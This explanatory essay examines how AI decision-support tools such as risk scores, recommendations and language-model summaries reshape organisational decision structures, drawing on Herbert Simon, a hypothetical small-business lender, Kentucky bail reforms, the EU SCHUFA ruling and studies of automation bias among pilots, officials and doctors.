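# How AI decision support changes the way organisations decide

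## How formal organisations make decisions

AI decision support is software that gives a score, ranking, summary or recommendation to a person who formally decides. Companies and public agencies use it to sort incoming cases, draft recommendations and condense long files, while an employee still signs the result. Even when the same employee signs, the software can change which cases reach her, what she has read before deciding, how freely she can disagree, and who has to explain the outcome if it turns out badly.

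A formal organisation, such as a company or a public agency, has defined roles, written procedures and a chain of authority. Its decision structure sets out who decides what, by which steps, on what information, and who is accountable for the decision. This structure belongs to the organisation more than to any one employee. Such structures are much older than AI, and the reasons they exist are relevant to what happens when an organisation adopts a new tool.

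### Why organisations divide decisions among roles

The best-known explanation of how organisations decide comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, whose book *Administrative Behavior* first appeared in 1947. Economists of the time mostly described a chooser who knows every alternative, can work out the consequences of each, and can rank them on a single scale. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled an early case that did not fit this description. In 1934 and 1935 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the playgrounds were for, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to split the money between upkeep and play supervision. In textbook economics, they would have shifted funds until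 the last dollar did equal good in both uses, but they could not do this because nobody had a measure of what either kind of spending achieved. Instead, each judged the budget by the goal of his own job. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

Simon used the term "bounded rationality" to describe how people mean to choose sensibly but have far too little knowledge, attention and calculating power to work through the whole problem. So they take shortcuts. They "satisfice", searching only until they find an option that meets a standard they have set. They replace a distant goal with a nearer one that they can measure. They also split a decision among specialists, whom they connect through channels of communication and authority. On this view, large organisations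 are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

The specialists pass one another decision premises, which are the facts and values from which somebody reasons to a choice. In *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, Simon (1989) argued that a role consists of such premises rather than a list of prescribed actions. Someone who takes up a role learns where to look for legitimate facts, which goals count, and what techniques to apply to them. A loan officer, for example, works out for herself whether to approve an applicant, using a minimum ratio of income to repayments set by one department, a credit report from an outside agency and a target for losses set by her superiors.

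Employees take most of these premises on trust, and Simon traced this to the employment contract. A new employee agrees to let the employer direct her work within a range of tasks among which she is fairly indifferent. This lets the employer, who cannot yet know which tasks will be useful, choose among them later.

Whoever supplies the premises of a decision therefore influences its outcome. *Administrative Behavior*, as quoted in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), states that final responsibility may rest with one definite person, but the components of almost any decision can be traced through formal and informal channels to many others. So a tool can alter what an organisation decides by changing the premises people reason from, even if it makes no decisions itself.

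Simon also had a test for whether such a tool helps. In a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist (2015), he observed that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce as information becomes plentiful. A computer or a new department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out. A system that adds a ten-page report to every file fails this test, even if the report is accurate.

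A standing objection to this account is that Simon trusted organisations too much. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* criticises him for assuming that the many contributions to a decision will fit together, and for giving little room to mixed motives and conflicts between departments. It describes organisations instead as rational in places but seldom coherent as a whole. The objection does not refute Simon's core claim that organisations divide work because attention is limited, but limited attention does not ensure that they divide it well.

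Simon also described a laboratory experiment in which groups of five must pool their information to solve a task. One group learns to send everything through a central member, and another learns to pass messages around a ring. The experimenter then opens all channels and swaps members one at a time until each group consists entirely of people who started in the other. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern, with newcomers adopting the way of working they found. He believed that someone had run the experiment but could not find the reference, so this is only a prediction. If he was right, a way of deciding can outlast everyone who practises it, and studying individuals one by one would miss it.

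### The four parts of a decision structure

A decision right is the recognised power of a role to make a given kind of decision, such as approving a loan up to a certain sum. Most decision rights leave the holder some discretion, which is room to choose among permitted outcomes in a particular case. Holders can also delegate by handing a task, and some control over its outcome, to another person or system. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what is decided. A manager who signs whatever her deputy drafts has formal authority but little real authority.

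Procedures are the steps a case goes through and the rules for each step, including what to check, in what order, and when to refer the case to someone more senior. Information flows determine which evidence reaches which role, and in what form. People usually pass on less evidence than they received. Passing on a conclusion without the evidence and doubts behind it is called uncertainty absorption.

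The fourth part is accountability, which means that someone must explain their conduct to others who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Someone who decides a case may answer upward to a manager, or outward to a court, a regulator or the person whose case it was.

In practice, changing one part of how an organisation makes decisions also changes the others. If a firm decides that only managers may grant exceptions, it changes a decision right, but it also adds a step to the process, requires someone to write a new memo and makes managers accountable for the exceptions.

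### A lender before AI

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 small-business loan applications a year, about 40 each working day. Each of its 20 case officers handles 500 a year. Four supervisors oversee five officers each, so their span of control (the number of people who report to one manager) is five. A small credit-policy team writes the lending rules, and an appeals desk reconsiders refusals.

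| Role | Staff | May decide | Usually reads | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case officer | 20 | Loans up to $25,000, within the rules | The whole file | A supervisor |
| Supervisor | 4 | Larger loans, and exceptions to the rules | The officer's memo | Head of lending |
| Credit-policy team | 3 | The rules, never a single case | Quarterly totals | Head of lending |
| Appeals desk | 2 | Whether a refusal stands | The whole file, plus new evidence | Chief executive |

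A baker applies for a five-year, $40,000 loan to replace an oven. The case officer checks the baker's identity, orders a credit report and goes through about sixty pages of accounts and bank statements. Repayments would be about $10,000 a year. Under the credit policy, a business must have at least 1.25 times that amount to spare, and last year the bakery had only $11,500, a ratio of 1.15. The officer phones the baker, who explains that roadworks closed the street for six weeks last year and that the bakery had $15,000 to spare the year before.

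The officer thinks the loan is sound, but she isn't authorised to approve it because it exceeds her limit and misses the minimum ratio. She can, however, choose what to ask and what to write down. She writes her supervisor a one-page memo recommending approval. She gives the roadworks one sentence and leaves out her only real doubt, whether all the customers have come back.

About one application in five goes to a supervisor, so each supervisor handles two a day while also managing a team. The supervisor in this case reads the memo but not the file. He sees a ratio below the minimum and an excuse with no document to support it, so he refuses the loan. The baker receives a letter that gives the ratio as the reason. She appeals and encloses the council's notice of the road closure and this spring's takings. The appeals desk reads everything, including the officer's notes of the telephone call,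 and reverses the refusal.

At the end of the quarter, the credit-policy team notices several reversals that involved temporary closures and changes the rule to let officers average two years of accounts in such cases. Under the new rule, the bakery would have had $13,250 to spare, a ratio of 1.33, and would have passed.

It is hard to name one person who made this decision. The supervisor refused and the appeals desk overturned his refusal, but the policy team had chosen the figure of 1.25, and the officer had chosen which facts to include in the memo. When so many people take part, there is a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each participant feels less responsible or others find it harder to tell who is responsible. The outcome also depended too much on the individuals involved. Another officer might have written a more or less favourable memo, and a less patient baker would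 have gone without the oven. Any fair judgement of AI has to compare it with a process like this one, not with careful, consistent people who read every page.

### The AI tools that now enter the process

The oldest kind of tool is the risk score, a number that estimates, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. A machine-learning model can compute the score from patterns in past loans, or a fixed table of points can produce it without machine learning, so evidence about a scoring system is not necessarily evidence about AI. A ranking orders cases, such as the files that arrive in a morning, so that officers open the most doubtful first.

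Language models generate text, so they can condense the baker's sixty pages into one or draft the memo that the officer used to write. Agents can also carry out steps themselves, such as requesting a missing tax return, running the credit check, filling in the form and forwarding the file to the supervisor.

Banks already use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection, and summarising and classifying documents, according to the European Union's banking authority, the EBA (2025). The trade publication PYMNTS (2026) reports in *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* that banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The evidence on agents in lending is weaker. Gibson (2026) reports in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* that 76% of banks expect AI to make decisions autonomously, but this figure measures expectations rather than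 practice, and it comes from research in which two software vendors, SAS and Microsoft, took part.

In *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), Taejin Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, connects AI decision support tools to Simon's problem of scarce attention. Park lists four things the tools can do for a manager: sort cases to highlight the important ones, propose options that would be hard to find, condense long material, and test a plan against "what if" questions. Park also distinguishes predictions from recommendations. If a tool predicts a default risk of 8%, a loan officer has a premise but must still work out what to do about it. If it drafts a memo that proposes an action and gives reasons for it, much of the reasoning is done before she begins.

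The person deciding can still depart from the system's recommendation, which is called an override. The opposite hazard is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice instead of checking the evidence, or to miss something because the system did not flag it.

The US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. In the period ending 1 November 2026, 25.0% had, according to the survey results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Finance is ahead of most sectors. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put finance and insurance at 33.9% in early May, when the national rate was just under 20%.

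Other surveys give very different numbers, largely because they count different firms. The Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a national bank. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but 32% when weighted by employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. None of these figures measures decision support separately. The Census survey, for example, counts a lender that uses AI only to write advertisements the same as one that uses it to score every applicant.

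## Helping a person judge versus changing how the organisation decides

A decision-support tool can affect an organisation in two ways. An individual effect works through one user's beliefs or skill. For example, a loan officer reads a score, learns that an applicant is riskier than she had thought, and decides differently. A structural effect changes the arrangement she works in, such as the route a case takes, the default (what happens if nobody objects), what the file records, who has the right to decide, or who has to answer for the outcome. A structural effect persists when someone else takes over her job.

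Two checks help to tell these effects apart. One is to imagine replacing the user. If a loan officer has learned from the software that restaurants default less often than she thought, she takes that knowledge with her when she leaves. But if the lender requires a supervisor to sign every approval that goes against the score, that rule will also apply to her successor. The other check is to keep the software's output the same and change only the organisation's rules for using it. If decisions then change, better information cannot be the reason.

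Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) point out in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much existing research looks at one person interacting with one system. They argue that a machine's output can also gain authority through delegation and organisational rules. An experiment with a single volunteer can measure how far people trust a score, but it usually leaves out the supervisor who later asks why someone ignored it.

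### One score in three places

Suppose the small-business lender described earlier, with its 20 officers and 10,000 applications a year, buys software that estimates each applicant's chance of default. The credit-policy team considers anything above 10% too risky, and 4,000 of the year's applications are above that threshold. One of them comes from a florist who wants $20,000 for a delivery van, an amount an officer may approve on her own. The software estimates his risk at 12%, mainly because his takings collapsed for two months last spring. According to a hospital letter in the file, he was recovering from an operation at that time.

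The lender could offer the score as an optional reference, behind a button on the officer's screen, without checking whether she presses it. She reads the letter, concludes that the bad spring is unlikely to recur, and approves the loan. A colleague who trusts the software more might refuse. Either way, the officer decides, and the score's effect on the decision depends on how much that officer trusts it.

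The lender could instead make the score the default. For each of the 4,000 riskier applications, the form arrives with "refuse" already filled in, and an officer who wants to approve has to write down her reasons for her supervisor. She keeps the decision right and can still approve the florist, but approving now takes more work than refusing. Each officer gets about 200 such files a year, so at twenty minutes each, she would need some 67 hours to justify approving them all. An approval also leaves a signed page showing that she went against the software, which will look bad if the florist stops paying. A refusal carries no such risk. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, observes that in both lending and bail, mistakes come to light only after a lenient decision, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

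Who decides under this arrangement varies from file to file. When the officer writes her reasons and approves, she clearly makes the decision. When a refusal goes through, she may have read all the accounts and agreed with the software, or she may have been too busy to review them properly, and the record looks the same in both cases. The credit-policy team chose the 10% line and the word "refuse", so it has decided the outcome of every file that an officer doesn't think about.

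Finally, the lender could use the score as a filter. The software then sends all 4,000 applicants a refusal before an officer sees their files, and the florist gets his letter the same afternoon. Each officer handles 300 applications instead of 500. The lender could replace all 20 officers without changing the florist's result, because the credit-policy team decided it by setting the cutoff at 10%. That team used to write rules without ruling on individual cases, but now it has decided 4,000 cases without reading any of them.

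The filter also changes what is recorded about applicants and who reads their applications. Nobody phones the florist, so his file contains no notes of a conversation. If he appeals, the two people at the appeals desk will be the first to read his hospital letter. If one in ten rejected applicants appeals, the desk will receive 400 such files a year. The officers see only applicants the software has already passed, so they have little chance to notice its mistakes.

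The filter may not be the worst choice, because it gives an answer within hours and treats two florists with the same figures alike, which 20 officers with different temperaments may not. But the score is equally accurate in all three arrangements, so the lender cannot choose between them by testing its accuracy. Organisations do choose differently, as police in Berlin and Amsterdam did when they built different routines around similar crime-prediction software.

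### Ways of combining people and software

*Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) sorts the ways organisations can divide decisions between people and software into three types. Under full delegation, the software decides without a person. In a sequence, one side's output becomes the other's input. Software may narrow the options from which a person chooses, or people may pick the candidates that software then assesses. With pooled judgements, people and software each produce a judgement, and a fixed rule such as a vote or an average combines them.

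At the lender, pooling could mean averaging the officer's estimate of the risk with the software's. If her estimate for the florist is 6% and the software's is 12%, the average is 9% and he gets the loan for his van. If the credit-policy team gave the software's estimate three-quarters of the weight, the result would be 10.5% and he would not get the loan. Neither the officer nor the software decides alone, and whoever sets the weights has considerable power over borderline cases.

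The typology shows who acts and in what order, although one process can fit two types. The filter is full delegation for the florist, but for the lending department as a whole it is part of a sequence in which software screens the applications and officers choose among the rest. The typology also leaves out how hard it is to disagree with the software. Officers who can dismiss a score with a click are likely to behave differently from officers who must defend themselves in writing, even though both come second in a sequence.

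### What a recommendation adds to a prediction

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) isolates part of this difference using bail decisions in Kentucky. Albright places decision settings on a spectrum, from people having no algorithmic information to having the outcome dictated by an algorithm-based rule. In between, people receive either a prediction alone or a prediction with a recommendation. Organisations often introduce the prediction and recommendation together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky already had the prediction when it added the recommendation, so Albright could study the recommendation's effect separately.

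After an arrest in Kentucky, a court employee interviewed the defendant, calculated a risk score and telephoned a judge within 24 hours. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail before trial. The score was meant to predict misconduct, meaning a new arrest or a missed court date. It came from a twelve-question checklist and involved no machine learning. For example, a pending case added seven points and a prior felony conviction one. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, and judges heard only the level.

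In June 2011 a new state law recommended release without money bail for every defendant scored as low or moderate risk. The scoring stayed the same. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but before the law, judges had waived money bail in only 32% of cases. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It recommended release for scores below 14 because it wanted fewer people in jail, a policy choice that could not be inferred from the risk scores.

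Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group. This figure probably overstates the recommendation's effect, because the same law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored.

To separate the two changes, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14, whose predicted risk was nearly the same. After the law, only those who scored 13 were recommended for release. The lower score had already raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", and it raised the chance by 12.7 points afterwards. The increase of 6.2 points includes the effect of the recommendation and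 perhaps some effect from judges who had only just begun to use the risk levels.

Albright estimated this extra part from the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changes but the recommendation does not. The gap in release rates there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio of these gaps suggests that judges had already used risk levels in about 80% of cases. After a correction for the remaining 20%, the recommendation itself accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 points. This is an increase of 30–40%, because judges waived money bail for only 16% of defendants who scored 14.

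A simpler check used defendants who had been arrested for misdemeanours and had a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label added almost no information. Their rate of release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made a lenient mistake less costly to the judge. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money bail when

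p(detained) × cost of detaining < p(misconduct) × cost of a lenient mistake.

Suppose a judge estimates that money bail would keep a defendant in jail with a probability of 0.5, which she counts as a loss of 3, and that release would lead to misconduct with a probability of 0.2, which she counts as a loss of 10 because she would be blamed. Her expected loss is 1.5 if she requires money and 2 if she releases the defendant, so she requires money. If she can share the blame with the legislature and her own part falls to 7, the expected loss from release drops to 1.4 and she chooses release, even though her estimate of the defendant's risk hasn't changed.

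Judges also seem to use the same kind of advice differently when more people are watching. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges up for re-election become much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before a competitive partisan election. Their behaviour returns to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct hardly change. Public scrutiny is a likelier cause than better advice, since an election does not make an algorithm more accurate.

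The Kentucky evidence shows more clearly that the recommendation mattered than why it did. Albright did not measure judges' fear of blame directly, and some judges may have followed the recommendation out of respect for the legislature or to avoid giving a reason. Still, none of these explanations requires the judge to have learned anything new about the defendant, so it is hard to see the change as an individual effect. The estimates for the period before the law are imprecise because they rest on less than three months of data. A recommendation in a statute may also carry more weight than one from a bank's software supplier.

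### When a score counts as the decision in law

European data protection law also has to distinguish advice from decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Organisations could avoid the rule if having someone sign off on an automated score were always enough to make the score count as advice.

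This question reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) after a lender refused a loan to a German woman, known as OQ. The lender had received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

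Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was too low. The court therefore ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

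The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If it had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its scoring under the rules for automated decisions. The bank could not have explained it either, because lenders generally do not have that information. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the credit agency must therefore comply with Article 22, as well as the lender.

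Under the ruling, the score's practical influence matters more than whose name is on the letter, but that influence is harder to measure. The CJEU relied on the German court's description of how closely lenders follow the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The CJEU gave no percentage, so a lender whose staff follow a score in 80% of cases cannot be sure whether the ruling applies to it.

If the florist's lender were in the EU and he traded under his own name (the GDPR protects people, not companies), its filter would clearly come under Article 22. The optional score almost certainly would not. Whether the default did would depend largely on what officers did. If they let 3,950 of the 4,000 refusals stand, a low score would lead to refusal in almost 99% of cases, and a court might treat the score as the decision even though an officer had signed each refusal. The SCHUFA ruling does not settle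 this because it concerned a separate agency, and a lender that runs its own software can better explain the result.

Kentucky's recommendation would probably fail this test, since judges still required money in about half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. Yet it changed thousands of outcomes, so a tool can change how an organisation decides even when its output would not legally count as the decision.

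The ruling did not make scoring illegal. The CJEU left the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's practice, and that court had serious doubts that it did. In February 2025, the CJEU added in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

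The text of Article 22 may also change, because the European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would have changed the structure of Article 22, but the member states' first compromise draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups. A later draft, described in the Council of the EU's April working document *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions but would let an organisation rely on the contract exemption even if a person could also have made the decision. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Parliament should settle its own in February, and negotiations can start only then, Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*.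 Until the two sides agree on a final text, Article 22 and the SCHUFA test remain in force.

### Objections to the distinction

The word "strongly" in the SCHUFA ruling suggests the objection that helping a person judge differs only in degree from changing how the organisation decides. Often nobody could say exactly when one became the other. Officers are less free to ignore an optional score once a supervisor starts asking why they ignored it, and a duty to give reasons becomes a formality if they can paste in the same sentence every time.

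Reliance is a matter of degree, from 0 to 100%, but its causes are less so. Two organisations that rely on a score equally may therefore need different remedies. Suppose loan officers at two lenders both follow a score 95% of the time. Those at the first lender do so because they have found it usually right, and those at the second because they have watched a colleague justify an override to an annoyed supervisor. A review then finds that the score is unfair to florists. Telling the first lender's officers about this should change their decisions. The second lender's officers may have known already, and will probably carry on until the supervisor behaves differently.

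A structural effect can occur without any change to the written rules. In the example, the annoyed supervisor has changed what officers have to answer for. One tool can also have both kinds of effect at once, as when an officer partly believes a score and partly fears the consequences of ignoring it.

A harder objection to answer is that many individual effects can add up to a structural one. Suppose the optional score exaggerates the risk of seasonal businesses. Officers made mistakes about these businesses before, but they didn't all make the same ones. If five of the 20 distrusted seasonal income, about a quarter of seasonal applicants would have been assessed by one of them. Once all 20 rely on the score, its error affects every seasonal applicant. The lender then lends less to the whole group, even though it hasn't changed any route, rule or decision right. Yasseri and colleagues include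 such correlated errors among the risks of combining human and machine judgement.

Replacing the officers would not correct the mistake about seasonal businesses if their successors trusted the score just as much, so the replacement check can be misleading. An effect may persist because the organisation has built it into its procedures, or because each new employee comes to the same belief. An effect is therefore structural only if it persists and something in the route, default, record, decision right or answerability has changed. By that definition, the mistake is an individual effect repeated 20 times. It may do more harm than many structural effects, but the lender could correct it by warning its officers.

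Repeated effects on individual judgments can, however, lead managers to change how the organisation decides. If the head of lending sees that officers agree with the software 97% of the time, he may decide that they no longer need to read sixty pages of accounts, and so halve the time allowed for each file. A warning about the score would then come too late to help much, because even an officer who distrusted the score would have little time to look for the florist's hospital letter.

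## Automation bias: why people follow a system's advice

Loan officers who agree with their software 97% of the time may have checked its advice and found it sound, or they may have stopped checking. Automation bias refers to the errors that follow when people stop checking. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes people using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the system's advice as a mental shortcut instead of looking for and weighing the information themselves.

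People who rely on a system's advice can make two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice even though available evidence contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. At the small-business lender, an officer makes an error of commission if she refuses the florist because of his 12% risk score, without opening the hospital letter that explains his bad spring. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't add up the figures on a forged bank statement because the software didn't flag it. Errors of omission are harder for managers to detect, because a count of overrides cannot include cases where there was no advice to override.

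Following a system's advice is often right. Suppose an officer working alone would misjudge 20 files in 100, and the software misjudges 10. She could halve her mistakes by copying it every time, and she would have misjudged some of those 10 files anyway. Checking a reliable tool less often can also be rational, because checking takes time and effort. Her reliance is a bias only when she fails to use evidence that she would have used without the software's advice. To detect this bias, a researcher has to know what she would have decided on the same file without the software.

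Obedience can look like automation bias from the outside. A loan officer may read the hospital letter, correctly conclude that the florist is a safe borrower, and still refuse him because the rules tell her to or because she would have to justify an approval to her supervisor. Some of the Kentucky judges may have obeyed their state's recommendation in the same way.

An officer may also follow the score when it confirms what she already thought about florists and ignore it when it doesn't. The software gives her confidence and a number to put in the file, but it rarely changes her mind. An agreement rate cannot distinguish any of these cases from automation bias, but researchers can do so by planting wrong advice in an experiment and comparing people who see it with people who don't.

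### The flight-simulator experiments

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who flew a simulated aircraft with and without an automated aid. The aid displayed scripted messages and used no machine learning. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the experiment in detail.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, and there were 100 of these events over eight short flights. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to press. The experimenters had warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were. The aid gave no message at six events and a wrong instruction at six others.

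Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map would have shown the mistake. Only one student followed none of them, and almost a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those without it. The aid prevented more mistakes than it caused, but the ones it caused were mistakes that students on their own almost never made. An organisation that counts only total errors would consider such a tool a success, and it would be right unless the new errors did more harm than the ones the tool prevented.

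The students underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in its accuracy cannot fully explain why they followed its wrong instructions. Those who agreed that it had let them "off-load responsibility" followed more of these instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered after the flights, so some may have been explaining away mistakes they had already noticed.

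Skitka's group then tested several remedies on 144 students, some flying alone and others in pairs. The researchers found no detectable difference in either kind of error when they added a second person, displayed the word "Verify" with every instruction, or told students in training that they must verify. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped a little. Students given this explanation followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result for pairs may not apply to every second reader, although second readers in organisations usually have other work too.

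In a further experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told students they would have to answer for different aspects of their performance. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Holding students to narrower goals, such as responding quickly, did not reduce errors. On this evidence, a lender that judges its officers by how many files they close per day should not expect that accountability to make them check the software.

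Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this finding came from a post hoc analysis. Careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

### Advice that fits an existing belief

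Public officials do not seem to defer to algorithms in every case. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more inclined to follow the prediction than the second.

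The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

Those participants were members of the public. When the researchers repeated the design with civil servants, they again found no general deference to the algorithm, but they found no selective adherence either. They ran this third experiment shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment could not test it.

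In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system. They trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and adding explanations did not change their trust. This selectiveness may help officers catch faulty recommendations, but it also means that a fair recommendation will do little to correct an officer whose intuition is prejudiced.

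Two differences between the studies help reconcile these findings with the flight simulator results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer more to an algorithm than to an expert, and people might rely too heavily on both. Their participants also had the contradictory evidence in front of them, whereas the students in the simulator had to look away from a moving target to find it.

### Professionals using language models

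Most of the recent randomised evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can score a doctor's answer against a known diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

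Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7). Because three cases came with sound advice for everyone, the loss on each flawed case may have been nearer 28 points. About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Because every doctor had access to it, part of the gap could reflect the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice.

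In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection of these, an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the rest, it ran in the background and the doctors worked unaided. When the assistant's top suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations where they could see it, compared with 38.8% where they could not.

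So in more than two-thirds of the cases where doctors seemed to follow the software, they would probably have given the same answer without it, because a case that misleads the software often misleads the doctor too. The remaining 17 points were not statistically significant in such a small study. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three, from 62.3% to 74.6%. That comparison favours the tool because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The tool's maker, Medsys AI, is also among the authors' affiliations.

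The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in a mammography study that did not use a language model. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

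Doctors can also be misled when they check a system's advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone, read a language model's answer with its cited sources, and then could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, those who thought that none of the citations supported the model kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought that at least one citation supported it kept their own answer in only 8 of 23.

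This study was not randomised, and physicians who were already wavering may have been quicker to see support in a citation. If the pattern holds, it does not fit the explanation that people follow a system's advice because they fail to check it. These physicians did read the sources, but only those the system had selected.

Doctors sometimes make the opposite mistake and get too little from good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points above the physicians without access. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a similar result in radiology, where AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. *AI Consilium*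 (2026) reports that AI improved doctors' scores in two later trials, one on managing patients in 2025 and one on diagnosis in 2026, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

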